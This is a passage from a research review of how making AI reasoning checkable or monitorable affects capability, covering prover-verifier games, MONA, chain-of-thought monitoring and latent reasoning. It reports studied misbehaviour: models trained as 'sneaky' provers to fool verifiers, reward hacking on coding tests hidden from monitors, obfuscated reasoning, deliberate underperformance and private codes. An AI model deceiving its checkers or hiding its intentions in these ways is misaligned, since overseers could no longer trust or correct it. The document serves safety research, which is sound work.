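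Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced that ideal overseer with a learned one made of two simple statistical models. One predicted whether an action belonged to intended behavior, and the other whether it belonged to cheating. Approval was the difference between the two predictions. The first two rows below come from Heath's reanalysis of data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and the third comes from Heath's best run with a learned overseer.

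| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath blames too little training for the fall from 99.9% to 11.9%, so it may not be the cost that Byrnes predicted. Heath trained the third system for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because a system that fails at nearly everything may not have learned how to cheat either.

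## Training models to convince a weaker checker

MONA is limited by how well its overseer can judge proposed steps. Another approach also trains the checker. A large model learns to write solutions that a much smaller model accepts, while the smaller model learns to reject wrong ones. An OpenAI experiment of this kind produced the best-known measurement of the legibility tax, a term that builds on Leike's 2022 discussion of alignment taxes.

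### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game built on yes-or-no questions. A weak but trusted verifier earns reward for answering correctly, while a more powerful but untrusted prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the right answer is yes and tries to deceive it when the answer is no.

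In one test, the question was whether a small image contained a plus sign of a certain color. The verifier could examine only part of the image, so the prover sent it coordinates. When the image had no such plus sign, the prover learned to send the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier learned to look there and answer no.

A reliable verifier needs two properties, which come from the theory of interactive proofs:

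- Completeness: when the right answer is yes, some prover can always convince the verifier.
- Soundness: when the right answer is no, no prover can convince it.

Verifiers learn to resist false arguments by training against provers that try to deceive them. Anil and colleagues tested this by freezing their verifiers and continuing to train provers to fool them. The verifier that had trained against a deceptive prover got a perfect score for resisting false arguments, while one that had trained with an always-helpful prover scored zero.

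Which model commits to a strategy first also matters. If the prover commits first, its best choice is to send messages that reveal nothing, because real information would help the verifier answer no. If the verifier receives the question before it picks a strategy, it can commit to the right answer and ignore the prover. If both choose at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores all messages and a prover that gains nothing by sending better ones.

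Anil and colleagues proved that these problems disappear if the verifier commits to a rule before the prover responds and before seeing the question. The verifier then has to pick a rule that works against the prover's best response. In this version, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing) is complete and sound. The researchers warned that a system deployed before training reaches an equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

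### Helpful and sneaky roles

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to mathematics problems, where the prover has to find the answer as well as argue for it. One large model plays two roles, helpful and sneaky, depending on its prompt. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with a right solution in the helpful role or a wrong one in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt is a request for a solution with a subtle flaw, supposedly for use as a study aid.

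Let h be the helpful solution to a problem and s the sneaky one. Let c be 1 if a solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. With E standing for the average over problems, the two sides try to maximize:

Verifier: −½ E[loss(v(h), c(h))] − ½ E[loss(v(s), c(s))]

Prover: ½ E[r(v(h), c(h))] + ½ E[r(v(s), 1 − c(s))]

The loss is zero only when v equals c, so the verifier does best by scoring every correct solution 1 and every incorrect solution 0. The second input to r is 1 if the solution suits the role and 0 if it doesn't. The reward r must be higher for any solution that suits the role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, it must increase with the verifier's score.

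Completeness here means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts all its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that a prover and verifier have both properties if and only if they are in an equilibrium where the verifier commits to its strategy first.

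This theorem can't be used to predict a legibility tax, because its assumptions rule one out. The prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, including one that is always right, and the proof assumes that the verifier can avoid all mistakes. The helpful prover is therefore 100% accurate at equilibrium. Real language models can't follow every such rule, and training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The theorem also counts a solution as right if its final answer is right, even if the solution contains miracle steps.

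### One problem through a round

Each round of Kirchner and colleagues' "checkability training" starts with fresh copies of both models. The small model, the verifier, trains first on right and wrong solutions to the same problems and learns to score the right ones higher. The large model then trains in both roles against the fixed verifier. Only the large model's solutions carry over to the next round, where they join the verifier's training data.

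OpenAI's summary of the experiment, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), includes this problem: Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father? The right answer is 45. The table applies the reward that worked best to six attempts, with invented verifier scores. If an attempt scores above the average for its role, its reward is the difference between the two scores, made negative if the attempt doesn't suit the role. The reward for every other attempt is −1.

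| Role | Attempt | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Clear working, 45 (right) | 1.9 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Helpful | A few cryptic symbols, 45 (right) | 0.2 | −1.0 | −1 |
| Helpful | Clear working, but 5 × 9 = 36 (wrong) | 1.5 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Sneaky | Clear working, but 5 × 9 = 36 (wrong) | 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sneaky | Clear working, 45 (right) | 1.9 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
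| Sneaky | Rambling, 14 (wrong) | −0.4 | −1.4 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the cryptic right answer gets a lower reward than the convincing wrong one. This breaks the theorem's first condition and could teach the model to give up some right answers that it can't explain well. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward to put convincingness first. They also tried one that follows the theorem more closely, but training went worse. They suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the style without learning to check the mathematics.

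The mistake 5 × 9 = 36 comes from a real sneaky solution in round 1. In round 3, the sneaky solution to the same problem multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and the father 75. Its arithmetic is all correct, so a checker has to reread the question to find the mistake.

### What the experiment found

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school word problems and models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the main verifier took about a thousandth as much computing as pretraining the prover. For comparison, they trained the prover's starting model only to get right answers. This model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible.

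The researchers measured legibility by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. After the last round of checkability training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's.

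*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracy as 60% after checkability training and 80% after training on right answers alone, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points. OpenAI reports that checkability training achieved half the accuracy gain of training on right answers alone, so the starting model's accuracy would have been about 40%.

How much the lower accuracy matters depends on how a developer uses the answers. Suppose a company uses only solutions that a person has approved. If people approve 70% of the right solutions from the model with 80% accuracy, the company gets usable right answers to 56% of its problems. If they approve 95% of the right solutions from the model with 60% accuracy, it gets 57%. These approval rates are invented, but they show how a less accurate model can provide as many usable right answers when people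 approve more of its right solutions.

Because of the time limit, a clear solution that takes two minutes to read counts as hard to judge, so the correctness-only model's poor result may partly reflect the length of its solutions. The researchers also left out problems on which a model's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round, so the contractors saw few of the easiest or hardest problems.

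### How much weaker the checker can be

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes.

| Verifier's pretraining compute, relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training; weak provers with poor legibility |
| About 1/1,000 to 1/60 | Similar training patterns throughout this range |
| Equal | Accurate provers with poor legibility; the verifier didn't become harder to fool |

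With the smallest verifier, one solution to the problem about Shawna's father began with repeated promises to define "useful concepts" and "useful notations". It then gave 3 × 5 as 190 dollars and concluded that someone had paid 385 dollars. If a verifier is too weak to follow the mathematics, the prover may learn to write whatever scores well. People checking a far more capable system could be in a similar position.

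When the prover and verifier are the same size, the sneaky prover may be able to predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen training settings could explain the failures at both extremes. DeepSeekMath-V2, described earlier, shows that training doesn't always fail at equal size. Shao and colleagues trained the proof writer from a copy of the verifier, and the verifier kept improving. But they also had help from expert graders and didn't test whether a weaker checker could follow the proofs.

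Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers from each round. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, but some attacks on a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute kept working until round 4.

The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

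### Where the lost accuracy might come from

Some of the 20 points may come from design choices that a developer could change. One model plays both the helpful and sneaky roles, and its accuracy in the helpful role fell toward the end of each round, while it was also learning to give wrong answers in the sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that sharing weights between the roles may have caused the fall. Training two separate models would avoid this but take more computing power.

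The helpful prover may also have had too little training. In the main experiment, each round ended once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions were as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones, and the next round began again from the starting model. Later rounds lasted longer because the sneaky prover took longer to catch up, and the helpful prover was most accurate in those rounds.

The correctness-only model lost legibility gradually, so a developer could also have stopped its training earlier, accepting lower accuracy in return for more legible solutions. If its solutions were still easy to judge when it reached 60% accuracy, stopping there would have given the same result without the game. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier version would have been more legible, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

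Two other possible causes are harder to remove because they are part of the method. First, a single reward covers both finding the answer and presenting it convincingly, so the prover can raise its reward by doing worse at one and better at the other, as in the table of rewards. Second, the prover works out its answer in the same text that the verifier scores, so a false start or rough calculation that helps it find the answer can also make the solution less convincing.

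The experiment therefore measured how much capability a model loses when both its working and its final solution must be checkable. It might lose much less if only the final solution had to be checkable. Kirchner and colleagues say their estimate may be too pessimistic for this reason, and suggest letting one model reason freely while a second turns its reasoning into a readable solution.

### Solving first and explaining afterward

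Kim and Lee tried this division of labor. They trained a solver on right answers alone, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The translator also had two roles. In the faithful role, it had to keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. In the sneaky role, it received the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. "Faithful" here means only that the translator's answer matches the solver's; the text may not reflect the computation that produced that answer.

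Kim and Lee also dropped the original theorem's requirement that the system always be right, so their theorem allows for a solver that makes mistakes. In their version, a verifier is complete if it accepts the translator's solution whenever the solution's answer is right. They proved that when the verifier commits first, the game is in equilibrium if and only if the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound.

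They tested the method on grade-school problems, using Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as verifier.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on right answers | 57.0% |
| The same solver, after translation | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

Translation lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, while Kim and Lee's version of the original game scored 34.7 points below the solver. But the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which the translator did 99.8% of the time. A translator could get the same accuracy by copying the answer below meaningless text. The experiment supports the method only if the translations were also easier to check, and Kim and Lee didn't test that with people.

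One sample solution gives reason to doubt that training makes solutions easier to check. The problem was to find the total number of books borrowed from a library over two days, given 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation gave the 42 and the 126 but left out the addition before stating the answer, 168. The sneaky translation gave the same two numbers and answered 126. In this case, training removed a step that a reader would need, which made the translation harder to check than the original solution.

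The experiment behind the 22.3% figure isn't a close replication of OpenAI's either. Kim and Lee used much smaller models and different training algorithms, told the sneaky prover the right answer, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Their version of the game raised accuracy only about a quarter as much as training on right answers did, compared with half as much in OpenAI's experiment. Some of the 34.7-point gap may therefore be due to how well this version of the game worked rather than to making solutions legible.

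The comparison also doesn't establish what causes the tax, because the new method both separates the objectives and gives the solver a place to work that the verifier never scores. Kim and Lee name the lack of reasoning before the proof as another possible main cause. To tell the two causes apart, researchers could keep the original reward but let the prover reason privately before it writes its solution.

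Even if translation doesn't reduce accuracy, it requires more computing at run time. In this experiment, the solver could write up to 2,048 tokens and the translator up to 2,048 more.

### What a separate explanation can establish

A translated solution can be legible without showing how the system found the answer. If a solver copied its answer from a leaked answer key, a capable translator could still write a valid derivation. That derivation would be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right, as with formal proofs that a model writes after reasoning freely, but it wouldn't reveal that the system had cheated.

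In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) call the first kind of assurance "verifiability without transparency". In their model, a person questions a language model about one claim and accepts the claim once it passes enough checks. Unlike the verifier in classical theory, the person can make mistakes. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted but gives a true claim another chance to fail, as happens when step scorers judge long solutions. Rejecting true claims reduces the model's useful capability, a loss that the model's own accuracy doesn't measure.

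Asking questions could reduce how much a person has to check, because they can request details only where they need them. The verifier in OpenAI's experiment couldn't ask questions, since it received a single finished text. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) studies how a weak verifier can learn to interact with a stronger, untrusted prover on tasks the verifier couldn't solve alone.

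### Asking current models for easier proofs

Newer evidence suggests that capable models can make a final solution easier to follow with little loss of accuracy. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to solve competition problems with full justifications, then repeated the test with prompts for a particular style. They counted a solution as accurate only if its answer was right and a judge model found the argument complete.

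| What the prompt asked for | Median change in accuracy (points) | Largest loss for any model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to follow | −1.8 | −14.7 |
| Harder to follow | −1.1 | −11.8 |
| Lighter computation | −2.3 | −13.4 |
| Heavier computation | +0.5 | −13.4 |
| Somewhat shorter | −5.5 | −15.6 |
| Much shorter | −10.9 | −31.7 |

Asking for an easier proof lowered the score by only 0.7 points more than asking for a harder one. Much of the 1.8-point loss may therefore come from adding any instruction about style. Shorter proofs lost more points because the models skipped important steps or asserted them without justification. Making a proof shorter can therefore make it harder to check, as in the librarian example.

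The more accurate models didn't write proofs that were harder to follow, either. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest accuracy, 86.3%, and its proofs were rated the easiest to follow. But a language model made these ratings, and the differences between models were small. These results also come from changing the prompt, so they don't show what would happen if a developer trained a model intensively for both accuracy and legibility.

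The reasoning behind such solutions may be less useful to a weaker checker. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models increasingly long portions of reasoning written by 12 larger models, and measured how often the small models could reach the right answer from there. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped less, but the correlation was weak (−0.35) and could easily be chance with only 12 models. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, fit this pattern and ranked tenth for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2 ranked first despite being among the four most accurate.

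## Experiments that keep the chain of thought readable

Kim and Lee's solver could reason in any way that led to correct answers, because a translator wrote the version for the checker. Other researchers have tried to keep the model's own reasoning readable, and some measured how this affected accuracy.

### A reward for staying in one language

The most direct measurement comes from DeepSeek. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its chain of thought, so when DeepSeek trained R1 it added a reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* defines this reward as

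words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

Training adds the language reward to the reward for a right answer, which can lower accuracy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a model can solve a problem in two ways. The first mixes languages, with 80% of the words in the target language, and succeeds 60% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points. The second uses only the target language and succeeds 50% of the time, so it earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Training favors the second way, and the model's accuracy on that problem falls from 60% to 50%.

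To measure the loss in capability, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for reasoning in the target language. The reward kept the share of words in that language steady, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, accuracy was about the same on mathematics and slightly lower on programming. DeepSeek published the results as training curves and called the loss "slight" without putting a number on it.

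This was a mild test because the reward only had to remove a limited amount of language mixing. In the published curves, the share of words in the target language stays above roughly 85% even without the reward. The model was also about a hundredth the size of R1.

DeepSeek did publish scores for the full-size model at each stage of its training. R1 started from the same base model as R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it first on a few thousand examples of conversational, readable reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that included the language reward, and then on broader tasks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

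| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After reinforcement learning with language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek blames the low scores in the second column on the small number of examples. The final R1 beats R1-Zero on two of these benchmarks and trails it on the other two, by 4 and 9 points. The two models differ in much more than readability, so none of these gaps measures its effect on capability. Still, R1 is more readable than R1-Zero and about as capable overall.

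### Whether mixing languages helps a model reason

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that mixing languages sometimes helps a model reason. They tested QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched languages in 77% of its answers to MATH problems written in Chinese. When they blocked it from writing English words, its accuracy on those problems fell by 5.6 points.

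Many of the language switches were short and had an obvious use. For example, the model would write "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence because the English word takes one token, while the Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. Li and colleagues also tracked a smaller model as it was trained with rewards only for correct final answers. Its mixed-language attempts were right more often than its single-language ones, so training made mixing more common.

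The 5.6-point loss probably overstates what a developer would lose. QwQ had never trained under the restriction, and DeepSeek's model, which had, lost less. Li and colleagues also barred the model from using English, which it seems to use by default for reasoning. On the English versions of the same problems, it switched languages only 0.6% of the time, so requiring it to reason in English would have changed almost nothing. On fill-in problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese than when it could mix languages.

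*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 languages and found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script notably improved accuracy. A language rule can therefore make a model more capable if it steers the model toward a language it already reasons well in.

Requiring a model to reason in the user's language reduces accuracy more when that language isn't English. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that this requirement makes models less accurate on difficult reasoning, with the largest losses in languages that have little training text. It does help on questions about local culture. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), models that reasoned only in Korean were clearly less accurate. Reasoning in English while keeping names, quotations and key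 terms in Korean worked best in most cases. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that removing a language reward raised a small model's accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English.

So the loss in capability depends on who has to read the reasoning. It's close to zero for an English-speaking overseer and larger for a Korean-speaking one, who may do better with a translation. Reasoning that mixes English and Chinese is also only mildly unreadable, since a bilingual person or another language model can follow it. These experiments give little evidence of how much capability a model would lose if it couldn't use a private shorthand that nobody else understands.

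### Text that helps models and text that helps readers

There is some evidence that models learn most from reasoning that people find hard to follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared several kinds of text for training a model to reason: R1's chains of thought, summaries of them, explanations written afterward, and correct steps generated by an algorithm. Training on R1's raw reasoning gave the highest accuracy, but people rated it the least predictable, least comprehensible and most tiring to read. They found the algorithm's steps easiest, but those steps improved accuracy least. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports the same pattern of ratings for text used to train Llama and Qwen models on a question-answering dataset.

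The models may have learned more from R1's raw text because it includes much that a summary leaves out, rather than because it is harder to read. Even so, a developer who wants readable reasoning can't assume that tidy examples will teach a model as well as messy ones.

The readers in a monitoring system will often be smaller models rather than people. Roytburg and colleagues gave small models part of a larger model's reasoning to continue from, and found that the reasoning that helped them tended to be long. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2 and QwQ-32B all ranked in the top four for helpfulness, even though they averaged about 3,800 to 4,800 tokens per problem and 16% to 31% of their steps nearly repeated an earlier one. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens with little repetition and ranked seventh.

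Length didn't fully explain the ranking, which stayed broadly the same after a statistical correction for length. It also held up when the researchers cut off each chain of thought before the right answer first appeared. On mathematics and logic problems, reasoning that helped weak models continue was also somewhat easier for weak monitors to verify. This connection was weaker on questions that mainly test factual knowledge. All of these results come from problems that every larger model had solved, so they may not hold for problems near the limit of a model's ability.

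### Two forms of the monitorability tax

In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues wrote in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a developer might deploy a slightly less capable model, or spend more on computing each time the model runs, to keep its reasoning monitorable. These two options correspond to Leike's two measures of an alignment tax.

The first form arises because Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought, since such pressure can teach a model to leave its intentions out of the text. In their experiments, a small amount of this pressure produced a more capable model, so a developer who follows the advice gives up that gain but keeps a useful monitor. During the training of one of OpenAI's most advanced models at the time, a monitor that could read the chain of thought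 caught 95% of two widespread kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for one that could read only the model's actions and outputs.

Developers can achieve some of the goals of putting pressure on the chain of thought in other, easier ways. For example, a company that wants to show users presentable reasoning can have a second model write a summary and leave the original text unchanged. Baker and colleagues doubt that developers can so easily find another way to get the capability gains and cost savings that such pressure may bring.

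OpenAI's later comparison of a smaller model that reasons at length with a larger one that reasons briefly is an example of the second form. The computing needed to produce a token is roughly proportional to the model's size. To take invented numbers, if a model a quarter the size needed six times as many tokens to reach the same score, it would use one and a half times as much computing, a tax of 50%. If it needed only three times as many, it would use less computing than the larger model, and there would be no tax.

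### What shorter reasoning loses

Developers pay for every token, so they have a strong commercial reason to shorten chains of thought. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measured what OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B loses when training shortens its reasoning. The training rewarded right answers and penalized attempts longer than the median for the same question. The penalty applied only when the model got the question right on every attempt, which should have protected accuracy on hard questions.

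After 200 training steps, the model's median chain of thought on GPQA science questions had shrunk from 681 tokens to 230. Anwar and colleagues scored legibility and coverage on Emmons and colleagues' 0-to-4 scales and took the square root of the product as a combined score. A perfectly clear text that leaves out most of the argument, with 4 for legibility and 1 for coverage, gets a 2. The average combined score on GPQA fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

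Accuracy fell too, from 50.4% to 44.3% on GPQA and from 77.9% to 58.8% on AIME problems, which weren't part of the training. In this experiment, the longer reasoning was both easier to monitor and more accurate. It required more computing, using about three times as many reasoning tokens on GPQA as the model with shortened reasoning.

A competitor might not shorten its model's reasoning this far, because doing so lowered AIME scores. A developer would face a harder choice if a method shortened reasoning without hurting accuracy, because the only loss would be in how well the reasoning can be monitored.

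### Gains that come with ordinary outcome training

Some training makes reasoning easier to monitor without rewarding monitorability. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and rewarded them only for right answers and correct formatting. In most of their tests, they planted a hint in a question and checked whether a monitor could tell from the chain of thought when the hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor caught, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly cleared, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

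Within the first 300 training steps, this score rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.09. General capability also rose in most runs, so these models became both more capable and easier to monitor early in training. The early gains are somewhat inflated because they are measured from the starting model to the best of several checkpoints, and some of that difference will be luck.

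Training on questions that test whether a model follows detailed instructions was the most reliable way to raise monitorability, but it didn't raise general capability on its own. A mixture of instruction, mathematics, programming and science data raised both. With this mixture, the larger model reached a peak score of 0.63, compared with 0.54 when the instruction data was left out.

Xiong and colleagues found no dependable link between capability and monitorability. In some subjects the two rose together, and in others one rose as the other fell. Letting a model write longer chains of thought during training could raise its performance while reducing the gain in monitorability. This seems to conflict with the results from GPT-OSS-120B, where longer reasoning was more monitorable, although the two groups used different measures. Coverage improves when a model writes down more of its argument,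 but a longer argument may still fail to mention a hint.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the models' responses becoming more predictable and to the models paying more attention to the prompt, which contains the hints. They didn't find that the final answer had come to depend more on the written reasoning. The improvement may therefore not extend to influences from outside the prompt.

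Penalizing bad outputs can also make the chain of thought harder to monitor, even if the developer never looks at it, because a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning as well. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes this problem and tests two countermeasures, which improved both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training.

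### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

A developer could also reward monitorability itself, most simply by rewarding a model whenever a monitor correctly predicts its behavior from its reasoning. The details of such a reward can work against accuracy. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a monitor reads the reasoning without the final answer and predicts whether a particular outcome will occur. The model earns 4 points if the monitor correctly predicts that the outcome will occur, earns nothing if the monitor correctly predicts that it won't, and loses 2 points if the monitor is wrong.

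For one group of tasks, the outcome in question is a wrong answer, and the test is whether the reasoning reveals that the model is underperforming on purpose. A model that openly plans a wrong answer and then gives it earns 4 points, while a model that gives the right answer earns at most zero. Accuracy has no separate reward, and *Learning to Be Monitored* warns that this design doesn't guarantee that training will preserve general task accuracy.

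Anwar and colleagues avoid using a monitor. They reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows it. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt earns

log(probability of its output after its own reasoning / average probability of that output after each attempt's reasoning)

divided by the length of the output in tokens. Take two attempts at the egg problem, one that reasons its way to 79 and one that reasons its way to 89, and treat each answer as a single token. If 79 has a probability of 0.9 after the first chain of thought and 0.1 after the second, the average is 0.5 and the first attempt earns log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If both chains of thought were so vague that 79 had a probability of 0.5 after either one, the reward would be zero.

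The reward ignores whether the answer is right, so the attempt that reaches 89 can earn as much as the one that reaches 79. It also ignores whether a person can read the text, so a model could in principle earn a high reward by inventing a private code in which certain words stand for certain answers. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalize the model when the outputs that follow a given chain of thought change, so that existing words keep their meaning. They also stop rewarding improvements in the most informative quarter of the attempts, which concentrates the training on the rest.

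They applied this training to the original GPT-OSS-120B and to the version with shortened reasoning, with a tighter and a looser limit on how far the outputs could drift. The first three columns show accuracy in percent.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | AIME | Average sentences of reasoning on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4 | 78.6 | 77.9 | 71 |
| Original, trained with tighter limit | 50.8 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 81 |
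| Original, trained with looser limit | 49.6 | 79.0 | 80.8 | 115 |
| Shortened | 44.3 | 75.5 | 58.8 | 24 |
| Shortened, trained with tighter limit | 44.8 | 76.7 | 60.4 | 32 |
| Shortened, trained with looser limit | 46.6 | 76.7 | 64.2 | 35 |

The original model's accuracy barely changed. The largest change, on AIME, was about 7 of 240 attempts. Its reasoning got 14% longer with the tighter limit and 62% longer with the looser one, which takes more computing. On a set of ethical judgments, a smaller model in the same family ended up writing about twice as much.

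With the looser limit, training the shortened model recovered 56% of its lost monitorability on GPQA and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks, perhaps because the model was reasoning at greater length again, but on AIME it stayed well below the original model's.

A chain of thought can become more informative without having more influence on the answer. Anwar and colleagues measured this influence using Du and colleagues' restarting method. In the original model, 42% of the chains of thought on GPQA contained at least one passage that clearly changed the chance of reaching the final answer. After training with the looser limit, 45% did, a difference that could be due to chance.

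Task performance changed most in a 7-billion-parameter model that earlier training had taught to cheat on programming tests without revealing it in its reasoning. At first, it wrote code that really worked for 11% of the problems. After training for informative reasoning, with no reward for working code, that figure rose to 49%, apparently because open reasoning made honest solutions easier to reach. Without the penalty that keeps words' meanings stable, the figure was only 21% and varied widely between runs.

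Anwar and colleagues picked this model because it cheated so much, so the 38-point gain doesn't mean that informative reasoning would make a normally trained model better at programming. Oversight improved less than honesty did. The monitor caught 1% of the cheating before the training and 37% of the cheating that remained afterward.

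## Experiments with models that reason without writing steps

To measure how much capability a model loses by reasoning in readable steps, researchers can also let it reason without writing and see how much it improves. If the bandwidth argument is right that text is a narrow channel, a model that keeps its intermediate results as numbers should outperform one that has to put them into words. In experiments so far, the gains have been modest or have turned out to have another explanation.

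### Feeding the internal state back as input

To write a token, a transformer turns the output of its last layer into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. It then uses the list of numbers that stands for that token as the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that skips choosing a token and feeds the last layer's output straight back in as the next input. The paper calls each of these outputs a continuous thought. After a set number of them, the model returns to writing text. On the egg problem, a model that uses two continuous thoughts per step would produce four lists of numbers and then write 79.

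The model still needs written reasoning to learn from. Hao and colleagues first trained it on worked solutions in text. They then replaced the first step of every solution with continuous thoughts, later the first two steps, and so on until only the answer remained as text. Training adjusts the continuous thoughts only to make the remaining text easier to predict. Without this gradual schedule, accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school problems, was 14.4%, below the 16.5% of a model trained to answer directly.

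All the models in the table are versions of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters according to *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), a later study that used the same training procedure. Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to test planning. The model reads a list of facts about invented categories, such as "every lempus is a rorpus", and has to find a chain of facts that leads to the right category while avoiding dead ends. The table shows the percentage of answers each model got right.

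| What the model learned to do | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Write its reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answer directly | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Use continuous thoughts (Coconut) | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same gradual schedule, with nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Same gradual schedule, with "pause" tokens in place of the deleted steps | 24.1 | 96.6 |

On GSM8K, Coconut kept two-thirds of the benefit of written reasoning and used a third as many tokens, counting each latent thought as one token. It also did better than models that had learned to skip some written steps and so used a similar number of tokens. Latent reasoning therefore used less computation in this test, but a model of the same size that wrote out every step was 8.8 points more accurate.

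The ProsQA result seems to clearly favor latent reasoning. Hao and colleagues attribute it to a continuous thought's ability to keep several possible next steps open, whereas text commits the model to one. They tested this by making the model switch back to text partway through. In one problem, the model gave its most likely category a probability of 33% after the first thought, then gave 87% to a category on a different branch after the second. On the same problem, a model that wrote its reasoning hit a dead end and invented a fact to get out of it.

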